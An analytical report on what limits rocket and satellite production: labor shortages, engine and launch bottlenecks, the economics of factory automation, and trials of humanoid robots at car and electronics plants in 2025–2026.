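Boeing's work at Michoud is unusually well documented because government inspectors are there around the clock. The Defense Contract Management Agency, a Pentagon body that also checks work for NASA, has about 30 people at the plant. In two years they sent Boeing 71 formal requests to correct quality problems, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of Space Launch System Block 1B Development* (2024). Agency officials considered that high for a space system at this stage. In one case, inspectors found metal shavings and Teflon inside a hydrogen tank, which then had to be cleaned and inspected again. Boeing staff had also worked from outdated instructions and presented damaged seals to NASA for inspection.

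Officials from NASA and the inspection agency blamed these problems largely on the workers' lack of experience in aerospace production. Experienced people were hard to attract and keep in New Orleans, partly because of the location and partly because other aerospace companies paid more. Boeing's instructions made the problems worse, because some didn't explain how to do a task or which tools to use. Technicians told the auditors they had to search through layers of documents for what they needed.

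NASA's Office of Inspector General found that poor welding delayed one product, the Exploration Upper Stage, by seven months. Boeing was developing the stage for a more powerful version of the SLS, and the welding left its fuel tanks out of specification. Welding was on the critical path, the chain of tasks that determines the finish date, so it was a real bottleneck. But the delivery date had slipped by more than six years in all, from February 2021 to April 2027, so the bad welds explain only about a tenth of the delay. The office also blamed supply problems, changes in which missions would use the stage, and NASA's decision to divert its funding to the core stage. Other skill problems may have contributed, but the office doesn't say how much time they added.

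At Michoud, Boeing needed to reduce mistakes more than it needed to add workers or hours. NASA paid for a workforce on this program for seven years longer than planned, which auditors listed among the reasons for the rising cost. Adding more beginners might even have slowed the work, since experienced staff would have had to train them and check what they did. Boeing was setting up more hands-on training, including practice on a mock-up of the shelf that holds the stage's electronics.

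L3Harris seems to have been short of both workers and machines. Its subsidiary bought almost $1 million of equipment for each worker it hired in preparing to double RS-25 engine output, so hiring alone probably wouldn't have been enough. The nozzles and turbopumps that were holding up engines in 2025 need a lot of skilled handwork, which makes a shortage of trained people plausible. But NASA has ordered only 24 new engines, so even with unlimited staff and machines, L3Harris would finish that order sooner but have no more RS-25s to build after it.

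It is harder to tell whether the industry as a whole is short of technicians. SpaceX told investors that the tight labor market had made it harder to recruit qualified people, especially for its AI business, and that it had lost new employees to other companies before it benefited from training them. But it accepted fewer than 2% of its engineering applicants in 2025. Many of the rejected applicants may not have been good enough, but a company desperate for engineers could have lowered its standards. These statements are mostly about engineers, so they are weak evidence about the welders, machinists and inspectors needed to run more shifts.

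### Engines and test stands

In late 2021, Raptor production looked like the main limit on Starship. Elon Musk told employees that SpaceX faced a "genuine risk" of bankruptcy if it couldn't make enough reliable engines to fly Starship at least once every two weeks in 2022, according to Payload's *Raptor Production Risks Starship Progress*. SpaceX needed Starship to launch its second-generation Starlink satellites, and Musk considered the first generation financially weak on its own.

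SpaceX was making about 180 engines a year, but a flight every two weeks would have taken about 1,000 if it reused none of them. There is no public evidence that unfilled jobs caused the shortfall. Payload mentioned production problems and changes in the leadership of the propulsion team. By autumn 2022 SpaceX had doubled the production rate, after switching to a version of the engine with fewer parts. That suggests the design limited production more than staffing did, although SpaceX may also have hired people for the line.

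Factors other than engine supply also delayed Starship. By autumn 2022, SpaceX was making seven Raptor engines a week, enough for about nine flights a year, but the complete rocket didn't fly until April 2023. Doubling the engine staff in 2021 might have produced more spare engines without increasing the number of flights.

ULA had a similar problem with Vulcan, which uses two BE-4 engines built by Blue Origin. The first pair for a flight arrived in late 2022, years behind schedule. It isn't clear whether Blue Origin was short of people or was mainly struggling with the engine's design. An upper stage exploded during a ground test in 2023, and Vulcan didn't fly until January 2024. On its second flight, a solid booster lost part of its nozzle, and the US Space Force didn't certify the rocket for military missions until March 2025. Extra workers in ULA's factory couldn't have shortened most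 of these delays by much. ULA has also been building up a stock of Vulcans, which suggests that it has been building them faster than it launches them.

A shortage of test stands could limit an engine factory's output even if it had plenty of workers, because every engine must pass an acceptance test before it leaves. SpaceX has 15 stands at McGregor for its Merlin and Raptor engines, and also uses the site to test engines that have already flown. In one week of August 2025, it fired Raptors there 24 times. Its flights over the following year needed at least three new Raptors a week, so that rate of testing would allow up to eight firings per new engine. Although many of the firings were development tests and actual production was probably above the minimum, the stands don't look like the bottleneck.

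Engine test stands could become a bottleneck if SpaceX gets near its long-term goal of building a Ship a day. At that rate, the Ships alone would need 42 new Raptor engines a week. Even if every engine passed on its first firing, SpaceX would need 75% more firings than it did at McGregor in one week of 2025, before counting any engines for boosters. It would need more stands, faster turnaround between firings, or enough confidence in the engines to test only some of them.

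### Satellites without rockets, parts or buyers

Amazon's satellite factory is the clearest example of a plant that could build more than its owner could use. Amazon lowered its weekly production targets while it waited for rockets, so doubling the factory's staff would not have put more satellites in orbit. A plant that makes 27 satellites a week makes about 1,400 a year. At 29 satellites per Atlas V, Amazon would need 48 launches a year to keep up, but ULA, which flies the Atlas V, launched only six rockets in 2025 for all its customers. Even with larger rockets carrying 50 satellites each, Amazon would need 28 launches a year.

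SpaceX has its own rockets, but its next-generation V3 Starlink satellites can't launch on a Falcon. It designed them for Starship, which should carry up to 60 at a time. By June 2026, SpaceX had completed the satellites' core design and expected to start deploying them in the second half of the year. Until Starship can deliver them to orbit, hiring more people to build them would not put any into service.

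SpaceX may be building even its current Starlink satellites faster than it can launch them. The Redmond plant averaged about 70 a week from December 2025 to April 2026. In 2025, SpaceX launched about 3,100 Starlink satellites, or 60 a week. It launched 556 tonnes in the first quarter of 2026, almost exactly the quarterly average for 2025, so the number of satellites launched probably didn't rise much. If it stayed at 60 a week, about 200 unlaunched satellites would have accumulated over those five months. This is weak evidence, since the mix of payloads may have changed and the plant may build satellites that aren't in the Starlink total.

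SpaceX could probably fly Falcon more often if it assigned more people to it. But it is moving its main production and development resources to Starship and expects demand for Falcon 9 to fall as a result. Skilled people may well be scarce across the company even if no single production line is short of them, because an engineer working on Falcon is not available for Starship.

Late parts were the main problem for the Space Development Agency, which is building a large satellite constellation for the US military to relay data and track missiles. The satellites need laser terminals to send data to each other and to the ground. The agency planned to launch its first demonstration satellites in 2022 but didn't until 2023, according to the US Government Accountability Office. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the delays were largely due to supply problems.

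Shortages of laser terminals and encryption devices also slowed manufacturers of the agency's next batch, which will have about 154 satellites, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Development Agency Faces Challenges Scaling its Growing Constellation*. In October 2025, 21 satellites that Lockheed Martin built for the agency launched with three laser terminals each instead of four, according to ISS Tracker's *Optical terminals still a bottleneck in Pentagons proliferated constellation*. Everything else on them was ready to fly, so extra assembly workers at Lockheed Martin wouldn't have solved the problem.

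Engineering labor may have been a second limit. GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026) concluded that the Pentagon had overestimated how ready some critical parts were, including the spacecraft itself, and that this gave contractors unplanned work. The Space Development Agency had counted on commercial satellite buses, the bodies that provide power and steering. But the buses and their software needed "significant, unplanned development and upgrades", according to a passage of the report quoted in Space4Peace's *GAO flags risks in Space Development Agency's missile-tracking satellite program*. More engineers might have finished those upgrades sooner, though engineers new to a project need time to become useful.

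The delays continued after launch. Breaking Defense's *SDA hopes to bring satellite laser links into use* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the agency was at least three months late in demonstrating that the satellites could communicate by laser. Building satellites faster can't make up for that kind of delay, and a factory might be better off waiting. If the links turn out to need a design change, every satellite finished in the meantime will have the old design.

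OneWeb had trouble launching the satellites its Florida plant built, and then the plant ran out of orders. OneWeb went bankrupt in 2020. Two years later, after Russia invaded Ukraine, it lost access to the Soyuz rockets it had been using, and 36 finished satellites were stuck at the launch site in Kazakhstan. The whole order was for only 648 satellites, which the plant would have completed in 65 weeks at its nameplate rate of 10 a week, so more staff would not have increased the total. The follow-up orders went to Toulouse.

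MDA's new plant near Montréal may face a milder version of the same problem, since its known orders for 2027 would fill less than two-thirds of its capacity. A company has no reason to staff such a plant for full capacity until it finds more customers.

### Pads, permits and chips

A company that wants to launch rockets hundreds or thousands of times a year can face many limits besides labor. For Starship, SpaceX says it will need more land and launch sites, more electricity, and plants next to the pads to produce liquid oxygen and methane. It also needs to build more engines and vehicles, which takes workers. But if only the factory grew, most of the extra rockets would have nowhere to launch from.

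SpaceX expects to have four working Starship pads by the end of 2027. Its plan to launch a million tonnes a year would take about 10,000 flights, so four pads would each have to launch a rocket every three and a half hours. SpaceX hopes eventually to refly a Starship within an hour of landing, and four pads might then be enough. At one launch per pad per day, it would need 27 or 28 pads.

Launches also need approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). After several Starship test flights, including the one in May 2026, the FAA required an investigation before the rocket could fly again. The agency has to decide that whatever went wrong doesn't affect public safety, and check that SpaceX has made any required fixes. Its current rules also require a waiver for Starship to return from space to the launch site. SpaceX can keep building rockets during a review, but if the design turns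 out to need changes, workers may have to modify or scrap rockets they just built.

SpaceX says its planned data centers in orbit would need far more AI chips than it can get now, and it has no long-term contracts with its direct chip suppliers. It plans to make some chips itself through Terafab, a project with Tesla, but has warned investors that this may not work. It doesn't expect a serious shortage of solar panels, even though the first of these satellites will need about five times the solar output of a V3. That is a company's forecast about its own plans, so it is weaker evidence than a record of parts arriving on time.

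### Is every bottleneck labor one step back?

One objection to these conclusions is that every shortage may be a shortage of labor if you trace it back far enough. Suppose a satellite plant is waiting for laser terminals. The terminals may be late because the supplier doesn't have enough technicians, or because it needs a machine that another company doesn't have enough people to build. Workers also design and build test stands, launch pads and chip factories.

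Labor makes up about a third of the cost at the factory and about half across the whole supply chain. Permits take labor too. SpaceX warns that as launches increase, the FAA's resources may become strained and its reviews may take longer. More or faster reviewers could help, at least with the reading and checking.

But extra workers raise output only if they work where the shortage is. If Lockheed Martin had hired 1,000 people to assemble satellites, it would still have been 21 laser terminals short. Even at the terminal makers, those workers would have needed training, machines and parts. Changing suppliers is slow too, because a manufacturer has to check that a new supplier's parts are good enough. SpaceX makes most of Starship itself, but it says that late or faulty parts from other companies have disrupted its production schedules.

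How far the objection holds therefore depends on how long you are willing to wait. Suppose a terminal maker needs six months to hire and train technicians, and a year to get a new machine. The satellite plant gets no benefit from the machine during that year, however many people are working on it. If the machine's manufacturer has to expand its factory first, the wait might be two or three years. As a rough guide, a plant can only make better use of its own workers and the parts it can already get over a few months. Over one to five years, extra workers at suppliers and construction companies can remove many of the other limits.

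A company in a hurry can shorten those delays a lot. xAI, now part of SpaceX, brought the first part of its Colossus data center online in 122 days, and did the same at a second site in 91 days. SpaceX compares this with about two years for a typical 100-megawatt data center on undeveloped land. The comparison favors xAI, because the first site already had a factory building and xAI could buy the processors from a supplier. Still, it suggests that the usual construction time isn't always the shortest possible.

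Some limits would remain even with unlimited workers throughout the supply chain. Cheaper labor would lower prices and bring in some new customers, but it wouldn't guarantee demand for a second OneWeb constellation. Launch sites need land where a failed rocket won't endanger many people, and more construction workers can't create much of that. Engineers can also learn some things only by flying. SpaceX still has to develop a Starship heat shield that survives repeated reentries. A larger team could build more test shields and analyze the results faster, but it would still have to fly the same shield repeatedly to find out how long it lasts.

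## What has automation achieved in rocket and satellite factories so far?

Automation has worked best on tasks where a machine can repeat one motion on rigid parts, such as welding tank panels or placing chips on circuit boards. People still do most of the wiring, plumbing, tile fitting and repair. Companies describe faster steps and fewer defects, but none seems to have published how many labor hours a machine saved per rocket or satellite. Simpler designs have probably saved more labor than machines have.

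Nearly all of this equipment is fixed automation, which a company builds or programs for one job. The table sorts the work by roughly how much of it machines now do.

| Work | What machines do | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit boards | Most assembly and much of the inspection | A quarter of the former time at MDA |
| Satellite testing | Many of the measurements | Months cut to days at Amazon |
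| Tank welding | The weld, but not preparation or repair | No public figure for hours |
| Carbon-fiber structures | Laying the fiber | No public figure for hours |
| Engine parts | Printing complicated shapes | Faster redesign |
| Fuselage fasteners | Drilling, and in places the fastening | Less rework with simpler machines at Boeing |
| Wiring, plumbing, tiles, rework | Little | None found |

### Tanks and other large structures

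Friction stir welding joins metal without melting it. A machine clamps two panels edge to edge, pushes a spinning pin into the seam and moves it along. Friction softens the metal, and the pin stirs the two sides together. Because nothing melts, the joint avoids many of the pores and cracks that form when molten aluminum cools, so workers have fewer bad welds to grind out. The method suits tanks because their seams are long and regular. Relativity Space, a California rocket company, uses it for the main structures of its Terran R rocket. Boeing also uses it at Michoud, but bad welds there have still delayed work for months, so the process still requires careful preparation and skilled people.

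Automated fiber placement machines replace people who lay material by hand to make carbon-fiber parts. A computer-controlled head presses narrow strips of resin-coated fiber onto a mold, layer by layer. The resin then hardens as the part cures.

Rocket Lab, which flies the small Electron rocket, has tried making the tank of its larger rocket, Neutron, both by hand and by machine. Via Satellite (2026) reported that a contractor laid the first tank by hand because Rocket Lab was still setting up its fiber-placement machine. That tank was strong enough for the expected flight loads but burst in January 2026 when engineers went beyond them in a water-pressure test. Aviation Week reported that the defect was in a joint. Peter Beck, Rocket Lab's chief executive, told investors that building the next tank on the machine would eliminate that kind of hand-made defect.

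Inspectors found a different problem in the machine-built tank, according to News Wire's *Rocket Lab delays Neutron first launch to 2027 over tank dome voids* (2026). The switch had let engineers remove joints and thicken parts of the domes that close the tank, but the thicker parts of a new dome contained small air pockets. The tank is too big for an autoclave, a pressurized oven that squeezes the layers together as they harden, so Rocket Lab had developed its own curing process. That process, rather than the fiber laying, seems to have caused the pockets. Engineers reproduced the defect and changed the process, and Beck said the next dome was the best the company had made.

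The flaw still pushed Neutron's first flight into 2027 (also reported in Wall, 2026, *Rocket Lab pushes 1st launch of next-gen Neutron rocket to 2027*). In late October the machine was laying a replacement dome while the Neutron team worked around the clock, according to *Rocket Lab Prints New Neutron Forward Dome* (2026). The machine probably saves many hours of hand work per tank, but so far engineers have spent a lot of time learning to use it well.

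### Printed engine parts

Most 3D-printed engine parts start as metal powder. A laser melts a pattern into a thin layer of powder, the machine spreads another layer on top, and the process repeats for hours or days. For larger pieces, a robot arm can melt metal wire and deposit it bead by bead. Either method can make a part with internal cooling channels as one piece, which workers would otherwise have to machine as several pieces and weld together. People still have to clean out loose powder, machine the sealing surfaces and inspect the inside.

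Rocket Lab prints the main parts of Rutherford, the engine that powers Electron. Each Electron has ten, nine on the first stage and one on the second. Via Satellite counted 21 launches in 2025, which would have taken about 210 engines if Rocket Lab reused none. That is close to the number of new Merlins SpaceX needed for its flights that year. But Rutherford is far smaller than Merlin, and battery-powered motors drive its pumps, so it has no turbines to build. There is no public headcount for the engine line, so the labor saved by printing is unknown.

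The best-documented benefit of printing is faster redesign. Relativity built and tested three major versions of its Aeon R engine in two years. James Harris, who runs propulsion there, told NASASpaceflight that printing lets the team quickly change the combustion chamber, injector and pump after each round of tests. Engineers mostly change a file for each version, where a conventional supplier might need new molds or tooling, though they still have to test the new part.

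### Satellite electronics, transport and testing

Circuit boards are the easiest part of a satellite to automate because they are flat and rigid, and the wider electronics industry already uses much of the equipment needed to build them. One machine places components on solder paste, an oven melts the solder, and cameras inspect the board for faults. MDA Space says that new machinery at its Montréal plant has cut the time to assemble and inspect a board by three quarters. The company expects to make hundreds of boards a day at full capacity. If that means at least 200, and the plant finishes two satellites a day, each satellite uses at least 100 boards. A satellite plant can therefore make boards in high volume even when it makes few satellites.

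The gains from moving hardware automatically are probably much smaller. Foust (2019) reports in *OneWeb Satellites Inaugurate Florida Factory* that automated guided vehicles carry components between stations at OneWeb's Florida plant. If moving a satellite by hand took two people half an hour, and each satellite moved ten times, the vehicles would save 10 labor hours per satellite, or 1% of the 1,000 hours estimated at the plant's nameplate rate. The vehicles may be more useful for keeping the line on schedule.

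OneWeb's pilot line in Toulouse also had automated test and data-collection equipment. Airbus' *OneWeb Satellites inaugurates serial production line* (2017) said this equipment would shorten assembly and reveal faults almost as they occurred. On a line that builds hundreds of identical satellites, catching a mistake early can save a lot of rework by keeping workers from repeating it on dozens of units.

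The most striking claim comes from Amazon, which said in 2024 that its new process had cut the test time for each satellite from months to days. Robotic arms help test and calibrate the communications payload, and liquid nitrogen quickly cools the test chambers to the temperatures of space. Amazon hasn't said how much of the reduction came from this equipment and how much from running fewer or shorter tests.

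By Little's law, a plant building 27 satellites a week would have about 235 under test at any time if each test took two months, but only 19 if it took five days. With the shorter test, Amazon would need far fewer chambers and much less floor space, even if each test took as many hours of labor as before. The labor saving could be anywhere from small to very large, depending on whether engineers used to watch the tests or leave them running.

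### Why people still do the wiring and plumbing

A fixed robot usually repeats a stored path, which works badly when the part bends. A wiring harness, or bundle of cables, changes shape whenever someone picks it up. A technician feeds it through gaps, feels whether a connector has seated, and ties it down without straining it. Machines can cut and strip the wires beforehand, but much of a rocket's wiring goes into spaces that are hard to see into or reach.

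The tanks and engines that pipes connect are never in exactly the position shown on the drawing. Because pipes are stiff, an error of a few millimeters can strain a joint and make it leak. Workers can adjust a bracket or refit the pipe, but a robot would need to measure the gap, choose a correction and have room to make it.

Starship's heat-shield tiles look like better candidates for automation because there are thousands of them and many are alike. But a tile-fitting machine would have to work on a hull that isn't perfectly round, keep the gaps between tiles within limits, and fit differently shaped tiles near the flaps. It might also need reprogramming after every few flights, because SpaceX is still changing the heat shield.

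Machines are good at narrow inspection tasks, such as checking whether a solder joint is missing. Rocket Lab uses ultrasound to look for air pockets in its domes. Deciding what to do about a flaw, such as the bad welds in the SLS dome at Michoud, takes more judgment. Rework is even harder to automate because each fault can need a different repair, and often someone has to take apart finished work to reach it.

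### Relativity, Boeing and Tesla

Relativity's founders set out in 2015 to print an entire rocket. By 2019 the company aimed to print 95% of its first rocket, Terran 1, according to MIT Technology Review's *Does the world need a 3D-printed rocket?* (2019). When Terran 1 flew in March 2023, about 85% of its mass was printed metal. It reached space, but an engine problem on the second stage kept it from reaching orbit.

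Relativity changed its plans within weeks, choosing traditional metalworking for the larger Terran R to get it to market sooner, according to Michael Bruno's *3D-Printing Startup Relativity Space Pivots With Aluminum Manufacturing* (April 2023). It still tried to print the tank domes, but the printers were too slow for its planned launch rate, according to Hackaday's *Relativity Space Changes Course On Path To Orbit* (2025). The company now buys domes, nose cones and pressure vessels from other companies.

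Printing speed was a problem because Relativity wants to fly 50 to 100 times a year and reuse only the first stage. Each stage needs three domes, since its two tanks share one. New second stages alone would need 150 to 300 domes a year, or one every 1.2 to 2.4 days. Relativity could have bought more printers, but suppliers already know well how to press or spin domes quickly out of sheet metal. Speed may not have been the only difficulty. Behind the Black's *New questions raised about the rocket startup Relativity* cites an Ars Technica report on internal documents that described a "large buckling event" with a printed dome.

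Boeing's failure was more typical of how robots struggle with assembly. In 2015 it began using pairs of robots to build fuselage sections of the 777 airliner. One robot worked outside the metal skin and the other inside, drilling holes and installing fasteners that mechanics had put in by hand. Boeing's *777 Quality Information* gives the number of fasteners as about 50,000, while the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing ditched the robots on its 777 line* (2019) gives 60,000 rivets.

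The robots had trouble staying synchronized across the fuselage skin. Workers worked more overtime, and some had to finish jobs after aircraft left the factory. "It was hard. It took years off my life," said Jason Clark, a Boeing vice president. In 2019 the company began replacing the robots in the forward and aft sections with flex tracks, rails that mechanics attach to the fuselage. A drill moves along the rail, and mechanics install the fasteners by hand.

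Boeing disputes, with some justification, that dropping the robots ended its automation project. Robots still assemble the middle of the fuselage, and the drilling elsewhere is still automatic. Boeing also still designs panels with features such as matching pilot holes, so that they line up with each other instead of relying on a large fixture. It says the new method gives better quality than either the robots or the old process. But Boeing planned no change in total 777 staffing when it dropped the robots, which suggests they weren't saving much labor, since it should otherwise have needed more mechanics to replace them.

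Tesla made a similar mistake on a larger scale. According to Fortune (2019), it tried to build a fully automated car factory in Fremont, California, and later added a tent outside so that people could do more work by hand. The Los Angeles Times reported that this automation had undermined early production of the Model 3. In April 2018, Musk publicly admitted that Tesla had automated too much and said the mistake was his.

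These failures had different immediate causes, but all three companies committed to automating a whole job before showing that the machines could keep up. Assembly robots also have to cope with parts that vary. If a panel sits two millimeters out of place, a mechanic moves the drill, but a robot without the right sensors and software drills in the wrong place. When engineers move a bracket, a mechanic can follow a new drawing, but someone has to reprogram the robot, test it and show that the new process is sound.

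Some kinds of automation suit frequent design changes. Printing engine parts is one, because a printer needs little new tooling for each version. Relativity gave up printing domes, which it needed to make quickly, but kept printing engines because their designs changed often.

### SpaceX's five-step rule

SpaceX has a rule meant to prevent this kind of mistake, which it calls "The Algorithm". SpaceX lists the steps in this order:

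1. Question the requirements.
2. Delete parts and processes that aren't necessary.
3. Optimize the ones that remain.
4. Shorten cycle times.
5. Automate, but only processes that have already proved themselves.

Deleting tasks before automating makes sense because a deleted task takes no labor and needs no machine to buy or maintain. If a part takes 10 hours to make and install, a machine that does 80% of the work saves eight hours, while deleting the part saves all 10. Automating first can also waste the investment. A robot that fitted heat shields to Raptor engines would have become useless when Raptor 3 eliminated the shield.

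The examples in rocket and aircraft factories mostly support this view. Redesigns removed many parts and welds from both Raptor and the RS-25. Boeing replaced some 777 rivets with fasteners that were easier to install. Much of the saving on OneWeb's satellites came from making them small. It's hard to measure how much simplification contributed in total, partly because it overlaps with automation. For example, a single engine part that replaces five welded pieces is a simpler design, but it may only be possible because a 3D printer can make it.

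For the same reason, companies need to think about automation before the fifth step. Clark said the 777 robots had taught Boeing "how to design for automation". If engineers finish a design without considering how a machine will hold or reach each part, they may have to redesign it before they can automate anything. A sensible reading of SpaceX's rule is that engineers should plan for machines during design but wait until later to buy them.

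### How many units pay for a machine

Low volume is the other reason rocket factories have automated so little. The basic calculation is:

break-even units = cost of the machine ÷ (hours saved per unit × cost per hour)

Suppose a robot station costs $3 million to buy, program and approve for flight hardware, and saves 200 hours of technician time per unit. Each hour saved is worth $75, half the $150 used for the price ceilings, because the company would still have to pay for its buildings and managers. The station saves $15,000 per unit, so it pays for itself after 200 units.

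The station has to save 40,000 hours in total, however many units that takes. If the company changes the design once a year, at $300,000 per change for reprogramming and new approval tests, the station has to save another 4,000 hours a year to cover the expense.

The table applies these costs to four products. The production rates come from the estimates above, and the hours saved are invented.

| Task on | Units per year | Hours saved per unit | Years to repay, fixed design | Years to repay, one change a year |
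|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS-25 engine | 4 | 200 | 50 | Never |
| Falcon second stage | 165 | 200 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Amazon Leo satellite | 1,400 | 20 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Satellite circuit board | 40,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

At 200 hours saved per unit and one design change a year, a company has to build at least 60 units a year to recover its investment within five years. SpaceX builds far more Falcon second stages than that, and Rocket Lab builds far more Rutherford engines. But ULA launched only six times in 2025 and Rocket Lab 21 times, so similar machines would be hard to justify for their stages. Automation would also be hard to justify for the RS-25. Each engine takes at least 125,000 hours of labor, but that labor is split among many different tasks, each of which workers do only a few times a year.

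This example leaves out maintenance and interest, which would raise the break-even volume, and the value of better quality and higher output, which could lower it a lot. If a machine speeds up the bottleneck, the company may earn much more from the extra units than it saves in wages. Rocket Lab bought its fiber-placement machine before Neutron's first flight, so it was probably counting on consistent quality and speed as well as lower labor costs.

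Even if reprogramming robots for each new design cost nothing, the RS-25 station would still take 50 years to pay for itself. If it could also do ten such tasks instead of one, it would save 8,000 hours a year and pay for itself in five years.

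## What can AI and general-purpose robots do on a factory floor in late 2026?

General-purpose robots can now load and sort parts and fit simple fasteners, sometimes as fast as a worker, but most of the evidence comes from small trials at car and electronics plants. None seems to have done the wiring or plumbing on a rocket or satellite. AI software could probably take over a larger share of engineers' and planners' work than robots could of technicians' work, but manufacturers have published almost no measurements of the hours it saves.

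### AI for engineering, planning and inspection

Support work is a larger target for automation than production work. In 1999, about two-thirds of the staff at US missile and space plants were not production workers. Engineers, planners and buyers do much of their work on a computer, and AI software can help them draft design changes, update work instructions, program machine tools, compare a unit's test data with data from earlier units, and schedule and order parts.

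Technicians at the SLS plant at Michoud struggled to find the right instructions. A model that could pick out the correct step and tool would save time for both technicians and planners, but someone would still have to check that its answers came from up-to-date documents.

Automated inspection is more advanced, at least in car factories. BMW's AIQX (Artificial Intelligence Quality Next) system uses cameras and sensors to check cars on the line, including by sound, and sends results to workers' smart devices. BMW Group (2026) says AIQX is now a company standard that it may offer to suppliers, but doesn't say how many hours the system saves or how many defects it misses.

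For rockets, the most important measure of inspection software is how many defects it misses. Suppose an inspector takes about 17 hours to check 1,000 weld images at a minute each. If software clears 90% of them and passes on the rest, the inspector needs less than two hours. But if one of the cleared images shows a bad weld, the company could lose a tank. A careful company would therefore run the software alongside its inspectors for a long time, which would add work until the company trusted the software to clear images on its own. Rocket makers also have fewer examples of each defect for training the software than carmakers do. BMW sold 2.46 million cars in 2025, while SpaceX flew 165 Falcon second stages.

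In July 2026, Musk said SpaceX plans to train Grok on its engineering data, except for material that US arms-export rules restrict. IT之家's *马斯克：SpaceX的工程数据将被用于训练Grok大模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, inferred that the exception covers the core technology of the Merlin and Raptor engines, but not manufacturing processes, materials science or Starlink hardware. Two weeks later, on SpaceX's August call with analysts, Musk described a broader plan, saying that Grok 5, due before the end of the year, would learn from "all the data that SpaceX has ever produced", which would make it "by far the best engineer". He also told employees that the data would include their own work, according to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work* (2026).

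It isn't clear whether the August statement replaced the July one or just left out the exception. The exception matters because much of what SpaceX knows about building engines is probably in restricted files. Either way, the training should help support labor more than touch labor. Nearly 25 years of records must include many cases of engineers tracing a leak or a cracked part to its cause, and a model could suggest likely causes when a similar fault appears. The records probably contain much less about what technicians do by feel.

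SpaceX hasn't published figures for engineering hours saved by AI or announced plans to use humanoid robots on its rocket lines. When an analyst asked about robotics on the August call, Shotwell talked about robots as future Starlink users, and Musk talked about using robots to build factories on the Moon.

### How a robot learns from demonstrations

An older factory robot follows a path that an engineer has programmed point by point. Many newer robots run a vision-language-action model instead. This is a neural network that takes in camera images and an instruction, such as "put the panel in the rack", and outputs movements. Developers usually train one in roughly this way:

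1. People do the task many times, often by steering the robot's arms remotely, while a computer records the camera images and each movement.
2. The developers adjust the network until its output for any recorded moment is close to the movement the person made next.
3. On the factory floor, the network turns each new set of images into a short movement. The robot makes the movement, its cameras take new images, and the cycle repeats many times a second.

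Suppose a bin of parts arrives three centimeters to the left of its usual place. An older robot would reach for the usual place and miss. The newer robot's images show the part to the left of the gripper. People moved the gripper left when they saw that view during the demonstrations, so the network outputs a leftward movement. The next images show a smaller gap, and the robot keeps correcting until it reaches the part.

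Figure AI, a California company that makes humanoid robots, uses this approach to sort car parts. Figure AI's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* explains that a fixed series of motions can't do the job reliably, because parts shift and rotate in their containers. Cameras are less useful for judging grip, so the Chinese phone and car maker Xiaomi uses a second model that adjusts the robot's grasp by touch, according to ChinaEVHome's *Xiaomi Humanoid Robot Hits 90.2% Success Rate in Auto Factory Pilot* (2026).

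Robots that learn from demonstrations need much less reprogramming. If engineers move a bracket two centimeters, the robot may not need a new program. For a new task, staff can record demonstrations instead of writing code and building fixtures to hold every part in exactly the same place. In a press release carried by AAP, the Chinese robot maker AGIBOT says it integrated its robots into a production line within 36 hours and without custom tooling.

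The break-even example above included $300,000 per design change for reprogramming and new approval tests. The tests would still be needed, and they may become harder with robots controlled by neural networks. Engineers can check every point on a programmed path, but they can't read a neural network to be sure what the robot will do when it sees something unfamiliar, so the company has to test it on many variations of the task. Xiaomi's trials suggest that a new task may also take much longer to perfect than to start.

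### Robots in car and electronics plants

The longest well-documented trial took place at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, in 2025. Figure 02 robots picked up sheet-metal parts and placed them on a fixture, where conventional robots welded them. The Figure robots had to place each part within five millimeters and complete each three-part cycle within 84 seconds. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that the robots loaded more than 90,000 parts in more than 1,250 hours. The trial used two robots over 11 months, according to Assembly Magazine (2025).

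Those totals imply a slower pace than the 84-second target. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts took 30,000 cycles, or one every 150 seconds. The robots may have been waiting for the line, recovering from mistakes or working slowly. One person working at 84 seconds per cycle could have loaded the same number of parts in 700 hours, or about four months of full-time work. Figure also aimed for more than 99% correct placement and no human interventions in a shift, but it hasn't published results for either.

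Figure's public statements about the trial were less reliable than its totals. In February 2025, its chief executive, Brett Adcock, said a "fleet" of its robots was already doing "end-to-end operations" for BMW. BMW told Fortune (2025) that a Figure robot had only practiced outside production hours until sometime in March, and that a single robot was now doing the same limited chore during production hours.

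BMW is now testing the next model, Figure 03, on sorting parts into trolleys in the order the assembly line needs them. The robot works for four to five hours on a charge, so a second one has to take over while it recharges, according to Automotive Logistics' *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg*. BMW told the magazine it was still validating the application and wouldn't say how many robots it might use.

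Xiaomi has published more about success rates. In March 2026, two humanoid robots spent three hours at its Beijing car factory loading self-tapping nuts, which cut their own threads. They kept up with the line's 76-second cycle, and 90.2% of their attempts succeeded. By July the rate was 98%, one percentage point below the rate for human workers, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026). The robots had also started on two new tasks, sorting flexible side panels and folding parts bins, and succeeded in 90% of attempts at each.

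A robot that makes one attempt every 76 seconds fails about every 13 minutes at a 90.2% success rate and about once an hour at 98%. If a person has to fix each failure, one worker could look after several robots at 98% but not many at 90.2%. Humanoid.guide's *Xiaomi reports 98% success rate for factory humanoid task* notes that Xiaomi gave no cycle time with the 98% figure, so the robots may not have still been keeping up with the line in July.

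In November, Xiaomi released a video of its robots sorting the side panels for a full eight-hour shift, and said they worked without human help. *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory* (Maxam, 2026) notes that the company didn't give the number of parts or the success rate. Earlier in the year, Xiaomi's president, Lu Weibing, had compared the robots to interns and said they weren't doing "an official job", according to Supercar Blondie's *Xiaomi's humanoid robot has just completed complex EV assembly task*.

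The best results come from simpler, faster tasks. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports that the G2, a robot from PIABOT Robotics, completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours at an electronics plant without an error. A robot that made an average of one error per 1,000 tasks would still have about a 10% chance of completing that many without one. On another line, a G2 tapped holes in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with about 18 seconds for a worker.

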